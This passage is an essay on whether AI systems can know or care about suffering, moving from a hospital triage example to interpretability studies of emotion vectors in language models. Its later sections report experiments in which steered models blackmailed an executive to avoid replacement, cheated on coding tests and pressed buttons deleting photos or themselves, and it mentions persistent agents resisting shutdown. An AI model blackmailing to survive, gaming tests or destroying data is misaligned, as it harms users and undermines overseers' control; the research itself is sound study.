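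But the program's successes don't look accidental. If Irene's pain got worse, the program would move her up the queue, and it would do the same tomorrow night. The hospital's designers are responsible for this, but that doesn't make the successes a matter of luck, any more than a smoke alarm goes off by luck because somebody designed it.

Montemayor and colleagues have better evidence about patients. They cite studies in which patients told more to doctors who seemed emotionally attuned to them, and were more likely to follow treatment if they thought the doctor was worried. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) similarly distinguishes an assistant, which mainly has to be useful, from a therapist, whose patients need to feel cared for. These benefits depend on what patients perceive, so a program might produce them by pretending. Partly for this reason, Montemayor and colleagues think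 empathic AI would be immoral where it is possible. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* replies that their standard is stronger than the usual one in health care, where most definitions of empathy only require understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding.

The program can easily have detailed information. Its data include when Irene last had a tablet, how hot her knee is and how often she has turned over, and the nurse knows only some of this.

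The program can also give her pain due weight, if someone has settled how much weight is due. Véliz would object that the program's values are only "items on a list" with numbers attached. If a robot offers to carry someone's shopping, Véliz says, it is following an instruction and not responding to a reason, because it has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. The main reply, from Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), is that many desires have no feeling attached. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. On the most common philosophical account, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and a machine could have a state that does this. That seems right for a full-information test, which concerns what someone would want and not how the wanting would feel.

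Véliz also worries that a machine without understanding can only follow rough substitutes for morality. A designer who wants it to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The example shows a problem with simple rules, but it has become less convincing as an objection to machines in general. In 2021, Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. People now give language models reasons every day and get different answers as a result, although it is still disputed whether the models respond to them *as* reasons.

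Requiring feeling would exclude the program, but it would also exclude the calm surgeon, so the argument from lack of experience has to rely on phenomenal knowledge. Semler concedes that a system without consciousness would lack this knowledge, but thinks it could still have a good enough concept of pain, just as people can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched any. The system would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler adds that many people think it wrong to hurt octopuses although they can't imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer.

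Véliz could answer that these people have at least felt some pain of their own. Semler doubts that such limited experience helps much. Someone who has only been ordinarily sad does not understand severe depression as a result, and a depressed friend might be annoyed to hear them claim otherwise. This is true, but it shows only that a little experience may not be enough. Some experience could still be necessary. Semler admits that the case for moral understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative, because no such agent exists yet.

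The two are also arguing about moral agency. Knowing that Irene is in pain, and how badly, may be enough to decide what one ought to do. But even if Semler is right, the program fails a test that requires phenomenal knowledge, which Semler concedes it lacks. We would then have to ask why the test should require this knowledge of something that can order the queue correctly without it.

### A machine in Mary's position

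If Mary learns a fact when she first sees red, then the program lacks a fact about pain that it can't get by reading. It therefore fails an ordinary requirement of full information, even if the test doesn't also require vividness. It is also worse off than Mary, who had at least seen black, white and grey.

If Mary gains only abilities, as Lewis thought, the program may already have all the information and need only the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise pain. Perhaps an engineer could install them, as the brain surgeon does in Lewis's example.

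By recognition, Lewis meant recognising an experience when one has it, as Mary would recognise red the second time. Software can detect signs of pain in a face or voice, but the program lacks this ability because it never has the experience. Imagination is harder still to build. When people imagine red, they usually have an experience, if only a faint one, and an engineer can't give the program that and leave it without experiences. The engineer could build an internal model that predicts how a given pain would affect Irene and compares it with other pains. That would be useful, but it is hard to see why it should count as knowing what the pain is like, when the program already makes such predictions from the charts.

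Lewis might not have accepted the example. He thought that a state counts as pain largely because of what typically causes it and what it causes. If engineers built a machine with states that did everything pain does, he could have said that the machine was in pain. On that view, the machine would have gained the abilities by another route, but it would still have experiences.

### Failing the test, passing it trivially and falling outside it

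Now suppose the program doesn't care about pain. It wants a quiet corridor, so it sends the nurse to whoever is making the most noise. Irene, who is bearing her pain silently, has to wait.

Neither a program that ignores patients' pain nor one that wants every patient out of pain knows what pain is like. It seems natural to say that the first program's desire fails the test for this reason, but then the second program's desire fails too. The test would therefore not help anyone choose which of the two to buy for a ward.

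The program's desire for quiet trivially passes some versions of the test. If full information means everything the program is capable of knowing, as in the weaker account that Norlin thought Rosati might accept, the program may already be fully informed. Brandt's procedure gives a similar result because it changes desires only through pleasant or unpleasant thoughts. The program has none, so none of its desires would fade and all of them would count as rational.

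One could also say that the test does not apply. To give the program phenomenal knowledge of pain, full-information theorists would have to imagine that it could feel, and what it then wanted would depend on which feelings they gave it. It would rush to help Irene if they gave it one set of feelings, but enjoy listening to her if they gave it another. Nothing about the actual program determines which set is the right one, so the question of what it would want if it could feel seems to have no answer.

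This last difficulty is less serious for a system with states that would be unpleasant if it were conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* describes such a system. If a system already had a state that disrupted its other work and that it tried to end, it would be fairly natural to imagine that state as painful. That would give us some basis for saying what the system would feel, but not for saying how it would react to pain in others.

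The right verdict probably depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to show what is good for the program, it seems not to apply, because a system without experiences may have no good of its own. But a hospital manager might use the test to decide how far to trust the program's preference about Irene, and then it is fair to say that the preference fails, as long as the manager remembers that a kinder program would fail too. The verdict that the preference passes trivially is the hardest to defend, because it counts incurable ignorance as full information.

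### Intelligence and concern

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a far more intelligent program might still have a quiet corridor as its only final goal. Véliz uses the thesis to answer people who think that algorithms will become moral agents once they are intelligent enough.

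The thesis can seem to conflict with the claim that whoever fully represents suffering must want it to stop. If that claim were true, one might expect a brilliant program to work out what Irene is going through and send the nurse. But this expectation needs two steps:

*intelligence → vivid acquaintance with suffering → concern*

Defenders of the claim need to show only that whoever has the acquaintance will care. If acquaintance requires experience, a system without experience can become more intelligent without getting any closer to acquaintance. The indifferent program is then no counterexample, because it lacks the acquaintance that the claim presupposes.

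However, their claim no longer gives any reason to expect concern from intelligence alone. Anyone who hopes that very capable machines will be kind because they understand so much needs a separate reason to think that the machines also feel something. The machines might not try to gain the experience they lacked. A program that wanted only quiet, and predicted that feeling pain would make it care about the patients, would have a reason to avoid feeling pain, because caring about them would make it do less to keep the corridor quiet.

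If full acquaintance with suffering guarantees concern about it, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis needs an exception for systems that have such acquaintance. The exception might be small, because Bostrom is concerned with how well a system can achieve its goals, and a system could predict and manipulate people in pain without knowing what the pain was like, as a torturer might. There is also reason to doubt that acquaintance guarantees concern, even in a machine that felt pain, since an interrogator can remember his own torture and still torture others.

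*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection to Bostrom's thesis. It calls scenarios in which a superintelligent machine turns the Earth into paperclips "highly unrealistic", because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perhaps the two are rarely separate in creatures that evolved. But Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, and an unlikely combination of intelligence and goals is still possible. The objection would matter more for estimating how often such machines will appear.

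### Giving machines something to lose

If intelligence doesn't bring concern, engineers might try to build it in. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in *Preventing antisocial robots* that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to identify or imitate emotions while ignoring feeling, which encourages sociopathic behaviour. They want machines to be vulnerable and fully empathic. One of them, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, told Crable in an interview, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that such a machine would have internal variables representing its own health, which it would try to keep in balance. It would also have to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

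Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version in simulation. Each of two agents has either high or low energy. At every step, high energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low, and it stays low until the agent gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach the food, and it can either eat the food or pass it to its partner. The possessor learns to reduce its drive, a quantity that is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low.

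Possessors that received information about their partner's energy hardly ever passed food, and did no better than possessors without that information. The researchers call this condition cognitive empathy. In another condition, which they call affective empathy, they changed what the possessor was trying to reduce:

*D = D(own) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5*

These agents shared their food, and they and their partners stayed alive much longer. They passed food often because they couldn't tell when their partner needed it. When they were also given that information, they passed food mostly when their partner's energy was low.

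When the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing the food lowers the partner's drive by 2.95, which counts for 2.95*w*, where *w* is the weight the possessor gives to its partner's drive. But the possessor then has a one in ten chance of losing its own energy, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.95. Looking one step ahead, it should pass the food whenever *w* is more than 0.1. If *w* is zero, it should always eat, however accurately it knows that the partner is starving.

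This supports Christov-Moore's team in one respect, since information about another's need did not produce help. But there is no reason to think these agents felt anything. "Affective empathy" here is an extra term in a formula, whose size the designers chose. The result also supports Semler's view that a system can have desires about others without feelings. The possessor didn't need to be vulnerable either, because it would have had more reason to pass the food if its drive had contained only the partner's energy.

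Vulnerability was more useful for finding out what the partner needed. In a further experiment, the possessor could see only an outward expression, which the simulation generated from the partner's energy level. The possessor learned to connect its own expressions with its own energy, then applied this to the partner. This resembles Véliz's idea that people understand others' pain through their own. It worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of expressing their states. A program with nothing in common with Irene would have to learn from her reports instead.

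Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope designers won't have to add concern by hand. They describe agents that can wear out or break permanently and that try to keep as many future options open as possible. In an unpredictable world, such an agent often does better if others around it can still act, so it has a reason to protect them. It may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

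This would give the agent a reason to look after useful partners, but Irene can't do much for the program from her bed. The human precedent is also discouraging, since many of the prisoners who scored high on psychopathy cared little about other people even though they had bodies, could feel pain and were going to die. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, agrees that a system needs something like a body to regulate before anything can be good or bad from its own standpoint, but warns that a system could meet all the structural conditions for a stable character and organise itself around indefensible ends.

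Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge a practical danger, that an agent motivated to persist might resist people who tried to correct it or shut it down. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. That is possible, but the ward program could cause a new kind of trouble if it had to consider its own survival as well as Irene's knee.

### The cost of a machine that can suffer

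If a machine's vulnerability is only a number that it tries to keep high, the machine still doesn't know what pain is like. If its designers do make damage hurt, they have created something that suffers so that it will look after others. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) gives the reason to object: suffering is against the interests of whoever undergoes it, and we owe it to such beings to reduce it where we can. It also raises the question of how to measure an AI system's suffering, or even count the systems at risk.

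The number of artificial systems that suffer could be very large, because software is easy to copy. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes the fear of a "suffering explosion" that people might be unable to detect, let alone control. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reports that the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who used that phrase, has called for a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness.

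Metzinger has also looked for ways to prevent such suffering. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and experiences those states as real rather than as representations. Reliably preventing any one of these conditions would eliminate the risk. But a machine that had never met all four would never have suffered, so it would lack the first-hand acquaintance with suffering that was supposed to make it care.

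A designer might try to limit how much pain the machines have to feel. If Véliz is right that people don't need to have felt every kind of pain, perhaps one machine could have one bad headache, and the hospital could copy its memory into the others. On Lewis's view, those other machines might then know what pain is like without having felt any. But the experiments on torture suggested that people's grasp of a pain weakens once they are comfortable. If machines were the same, the hospital would have to keep hurting them or accept that their understanding would fade.

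Building the program without feeling would avoid causing it pain, but might not remove every obligation to it, since *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that systems with no experiences could have moral standing because of their moral powers. The hospital could give the program a weight for each patient's pain, like the one in Yoshida and Man's formula, and check whether the nurse arrived in time. The program's concern for Irene would depend on the hospital's judgement about how much her pain should count, and on other people's knowledge of what such pain is like.

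## Whether language models' emotion representations are vivid representations

The example stipulates that the program on Irene's ward feels nothing, but what happens inside a real language model is an empirical question. Researchers can record the model's internal activity while it reads about someone in trouble, and they can change that activity to see whether the model acts differently.

### Directions and steering

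A language model reads text as tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. It processes them in a series of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers for every token. Google's Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per token. To find a model's representation of fear, researchers look for a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list, much as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east. They seldom find a single number that represents fear. To measure how strongly a token's list *h* points in a direction *v*, they multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

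A direction can track a concept and still do nothing, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed although pushing the needle won't make the car go faster. To find out, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activity while it runs:

*new h = h + s × N × v*

Here *v* has length 1, *N* is the typical size of *h* at that layer, and *s* is the strength. A strength of 0.05 changes the activity by 5% of its typical size, and a negative strength changes it in the opposite direction. If the model then behaves differently, and changes of the same size in random directions don't have this effect, the direction *v* affects the model's behavior.

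### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who feels that emotion. The stories could not use the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers then recorded the model's activity on the stories and calculated an emotion vector for each word:

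*emotion vector = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions*

They also removed patterns that were prominent when the model read emotionally neutral dialogues.

To check whether a vector like this responds only to words that often appear in emotional writing, the researchers varied a number in a message and kept the rest the same. In one example, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user isn't terrified and the two messages differ by one digit, so the vector seems to respond to what the dose means.

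The vectors also affect what the model says it prefers. The researchers listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in pairs, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities were otherwise evenly matched, the usual Elo formula implies that the model would choose the one steered with "blissful" about 77% of the time, and the one steered with "hostile" about 15% of the time. But the model only stated preferences and never had to carry out the activities it chose.

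The model had to act in the tests of misconduct. In one, it played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write code that summed a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could, but it could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The researchers steered the model at a strength of 0.05 in both.

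| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so steering towards a negative emotion did not always make the model behave worse.

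Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but steering towards "desperate" could make the model cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed. In the second case, a reader could not have told from the text that anything had changed, so it is important to measure a model's choices separately from its tone.

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions". They mean that it behaves somewhat like a person who has an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help produce this behaviour. They do not claim that it feels anything, and say their work does not address whether a language model could. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

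### Critics and replications

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object that "functional emotion" leaves out much of what emotions do. Their objection doesn't depend on a model lacking a face or heartbeat. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster, they remember threatening things better and they prepare to act. These changes persist for a while and fade as the danger passes. Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions help people interpret situations and reorganise how they think, and that the study gives partial support only for the first of these roles.

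One of their arguments is that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. Because the method averages over 1,200 stories, it would produce one vector per word even if the model handled every instance of fear differently. Finding 171 vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model has 171 distinct emotional states. But the steering results don't depend on the model having such states.

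They also say flatly that the vectors don't narrow attention or speed up decisions, but the study did not test this. For each token, a language model computes how much to draw on each earlier one, so an "afraid" vector could make it give more weight to tokens about threats. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams lists effects on attention, memory and the interpretation of ambiguous situations among the things researchers have yet to test in these models.

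Zare compares the findings with four standards philosophers have proposed for deciding whether a language model represents a belief. The representation should affect what the model does, work across different subjects, be coherent and be accurate. Steering is good evidence that emotion representations affect what the model does, but not that they produce the coordinated changes in attention and memory that emotions involve. Accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because fear is not true or false in the way a belief is. The closest equivalent is whether the fear is appropriate, which nobody can determine from a model's activity without first judging what the situation calls for. Full-information theorists faced the same problem with the idea of due weight.

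Zare also concedes a simpler explanation, that a model may learn how emotions relate to one another by predicting people's writing, without having any emotions of its own. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, gives some support to this. He repeated the 171-word analysis on a version of Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained to act as an assistant. The main dimension of variation again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and it correlated with people's ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. But much of this structure was already present in the fixed list of numbers the model starts with for each token, before it processes any context. The correlation there was 0.48. These lists can't explain the Tylenol result, which depends on context, but they explain why an orderly arrangement of emotion representations is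 weak evidence that a model has emotions. Hollowell did not test steering.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, studied 20 emotions in nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. According to a separate emotion classifier, steering changed the emotion of the text as intended in 37 of 40 cases. But unlike in Claude, the vectors for opposites such as "happy" and "sad" never pointed in opposite directions. Jeong measured how the models wrote, not what they chose, so the results are better evidence that emotion representations affect a model's tone than that they affect its conduct.

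### Representing distress, being in distress and feeling it

Suppose Irene can't sleep and tells the hospital's chatbot that her knee is burning and her next tablet isn't due until five. The chatbot may represent her as distressed. It may also be in a state that works like distress, or feel distress itself. These three claims need different evidence.

There is good evidence for the first. Using dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate sets of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. So while the model writes as the chatbot, it can represent Irene's distress separately from the chatbot's calm. The "other speaker" vectors also seemed to include some information about how the current speaker might react. In a related test, the "loving" vector became more active just before the assistant's reply, whether the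 user was frightened, angry or bored. A model can therefore represent someone's distress and prepare a kind answer without representing its own character as distressed.

The same two sets of vectors represented the emotions of users, the assistant, and people known only as "Person 1" and "Person 2", which is one reason to doubt that they amount to distress in the model. Iwan Williams points out that an actor playing an injured man has to keep track of the man's pain but isn't in pain himself. The vectors may be like the actor's beliefs about the part. They also mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant, although their methods could have missed one.

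A state that works like distress should also make the model try to end it. People with headaches, for example, take painkillers, which relieve the pain without treating its cause. None of the three studies that Iwan Williams examines tested whether a model would do something similar. Zare proposes testing whether actually running out of computing budget reorganises an agent's planning in a way that reading about a shrinking budget does not. In one coding session, Claude's "desperate" vector became more active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens, but that could have been a response to the sentence about the budget.

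Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation that belonged more clearly to the model. They compared activity on sentences about pain with activity on sentences about fear, other bad events and harmless bodily sensations, and found a pain direction in 25 models whose internals are open to researchers. It responded when someone harmed the model in a conversation, but not when the user was suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. If this is right, the model represents a user's suffering separately from harm to itself, so strengthening one representation need not strengthen the other.

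Tagliabue and colleagues then used the pain direction to steer several versions of Qwen 2.5 that they had trained further. These models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model or themselves in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did so even when pressing the button gave them nothing in return. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction disrupts harm avoidance more than it motivates escape. Because the direction makes models destroy things for no benefit, the state it produces does not work much like ordinary pain.

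Two months later, measurements in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) supported the difference between harm to the model and harm to the user in some early and middle layers, but contradicted it in the late ones. Ferrara also asked steered models what had changed in them. The largest model never named pain in 2,880 trials, although a simple statistical test could identify the pain state from its activity almost perfectly. With the pain direction added, the same model deleted photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials. A model's reports can therefore miss a state that strongly affects its behavior. This makes them a poor guide to whether it feels anything, and none of these experiments provides a better one.

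### The five senses of "vivid"

The vectors fit the first sense, attention, fairly well. A model has learned many facts about painkillers that don't affect most of its answers, but the "terrified" vector becomes active when an overdose matters to the reply. This is close to having the danger in mind at that moment.

Emotion representations do much worse on detail. Each vector is an average over stories about pawn shops, delayed flights and fallen trees, and averaging removes details found in only one story. So the "afraid" vector contains nothing about where Irene's knee hurts or when she had her last tablet. The model may represent these details elsewhere, and they may affect how active the vector is, but strengthening the vector would not add any detail.

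People without mental images reacted bodily to the thought of a shock but reported little fear, so the bodily part of feeling has to be separated from the reported part. A language model has no body, so it can't have the bodily part. Its emotion vectors are like feelings in that they can affect its behavior, even when the text shows no emotion. It is unknown whether any experience accompanies these effects.

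Language models' emotion representations provide no evidence of phenomenal knowledge. The researchers obtained them from stories written by a model that had learned from people's descriptions, which is like giving Mary, who has never seen color, more books about it. If knowing what pain is like requires having felt it, or something very similar, a more active pain vector doesn't bring the model any closer to knowing. Even if such experience isn't required, someone would still have to show that the vector does more than help the model predict how people in pain speak and act.

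The Tylenol test is some evidence that the model gives facts due weight, because its activity changed with the danger. But steering altered its choices without giving it any new facts, and a desperate assistant gave its own survival too much weight. Kinder emotions can also mislead the model. One user in the study was afraid to paint disasters because they believed their paintings came true. Claude normally suggested ways to test this belief, but with the "loving" vector strengthened, it called the paintings a "profound gift".

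Ordinary emotional language can have a similar effect. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in tests of seven models, adding emotional context changed how acceptable the models rated various actions. In up to 20% of cases on one set of questions, it reversed which of two claims a model rated more reasonable. People who judged the same material did not show these systematic shifts.

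### An experiment on another's suffering

Researchers would have to strengthen a model's representation of someone else's suffering and observe its choices to find out whether that representation can play the role of vividness in a full-information test. Existing studies show why examining the model's wording isn't enough. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), steering changed how negotiating models apologised and expressed gratitude, but did not significantly change how often they reached agreement or at what price. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering towards altruism changed both what models wrote and how they played, but with strong steering their stated reasons sometimes did not match their final choices.

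The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *Social Priors* (2026) compares prosocial and antisocial versions of a model. Steering the model along emotion directions by up to four times the natural difference between the two versions changed how much money it gave away by at most 13 cents, although stronger steering had more effect. A direction that detects empathy in a model's activity also may not produce empathy, and *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) examines this gap. These studies steered emotions or traits such as altruism, whereas the question here concerns the pain of one particular person.

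In one possible experiment, a language model reads a note about Irene's pain and decides whether the night nurse should visit her now or first finish counting the medicines in the cupboard. It answers with a single letter, so the answer can't vary in tone. The researchers vary Irene's pain from 1 to 10 and the number of minutes a visit would delay the count. They build a vector by comparing dialogues in which the other speaker is in pain with similar dialogues in which the other speaker is frightened or bored. They add the vector only while the model reads about Irene, at a strength within the range that occurs naturally.

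*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows that steering of this kind can change a model's choices. When the researchers added a "preference vector" to one task and subtracted it from another, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. A random direction had no effect. But the preference vector represented how much the model preferred a task, whereas the new experiment would strengthen only the representation of Irene's pain and leave open whether the model then wants to help.

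The results could be fitted to this formula:

*log-odds of visiting Irene = a + (b + e × s) × pain − c × minutes + d × s*

Here *s* is the steering strength, *b* is how much each point of pain counts without steering, and *c* is how much each minute of delay counts. If *d* is positive and *e* is zero, steering makes a visit more likely by the same amount whether Irene's pain is 1 or 9, which looks like a mere push toward visiting. If *e* is positive, steering makes the model respond more to differences in her pain. That is closer to what defenders of vividness hope for, but it would not show that the model now gives her pain the right weight.

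The experiment also needs to check whether steering changes the model's beliefs. Steering might make the model believe that Irene's pain is 8 when her note says 5. It would then send the nurse because it had the facts wrong, like the film viewer who cancelled an operation. So the researchers should also ask the steered model how bad her pain is, and use only steering strengths that don't change its answer. A change in its choice would then be harder to explain by a change in its beliefs.

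To test whether steering changes only the model's tone, researchers could have the model write Irene a message after it has chosen, and ask people who don't know about the steering to rate the message's warmth. For comparison, they would instruct an unsteered model to write warmly, and adjust the instruction until its messages were rated equally warm. If only the steered model became more willing to interrupt the cupboard count, the effect would go beyond tone. The researchers should also swap the letters for the two options, and try random directions that disrupt the model's output equally, as Ferrara did. They could also usefully compare the effect of adding the model's own pain direction, because a vector that strengthened the wrong kind of pain might make the model less helpful.

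Two more options would make the results easier to interpret. One would let the model switch off the microphone by Irene's bed. If steering made it choose this as often as a visit, it might be avoiding reports of her pain, much as a person in personal distress leaves the room. The other would replace the cupboard with Walter, a patient in worse pain whose note the researchers don't steer on. If the model stopped choosing Walter when they steered on Irene's note, it would be making the same mistake as the listeners who moved Sheri up the waiting list. The researchers could then steer on both notes equally and see whether it chose him again.

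If the steered model helped Irene more while its estimate of her pain stayed the same, the representation would be affecting the model in some way other than informing it about her pain, whether or not the model felt anything. If the model didn't help her more, someone who thinks that fully representing suffering entails wanting it to stop could reply that the vector wasn't a full representation. To keep that reply from being true by definition, they would have to say before the experiment what would count as a full representation in a language model.
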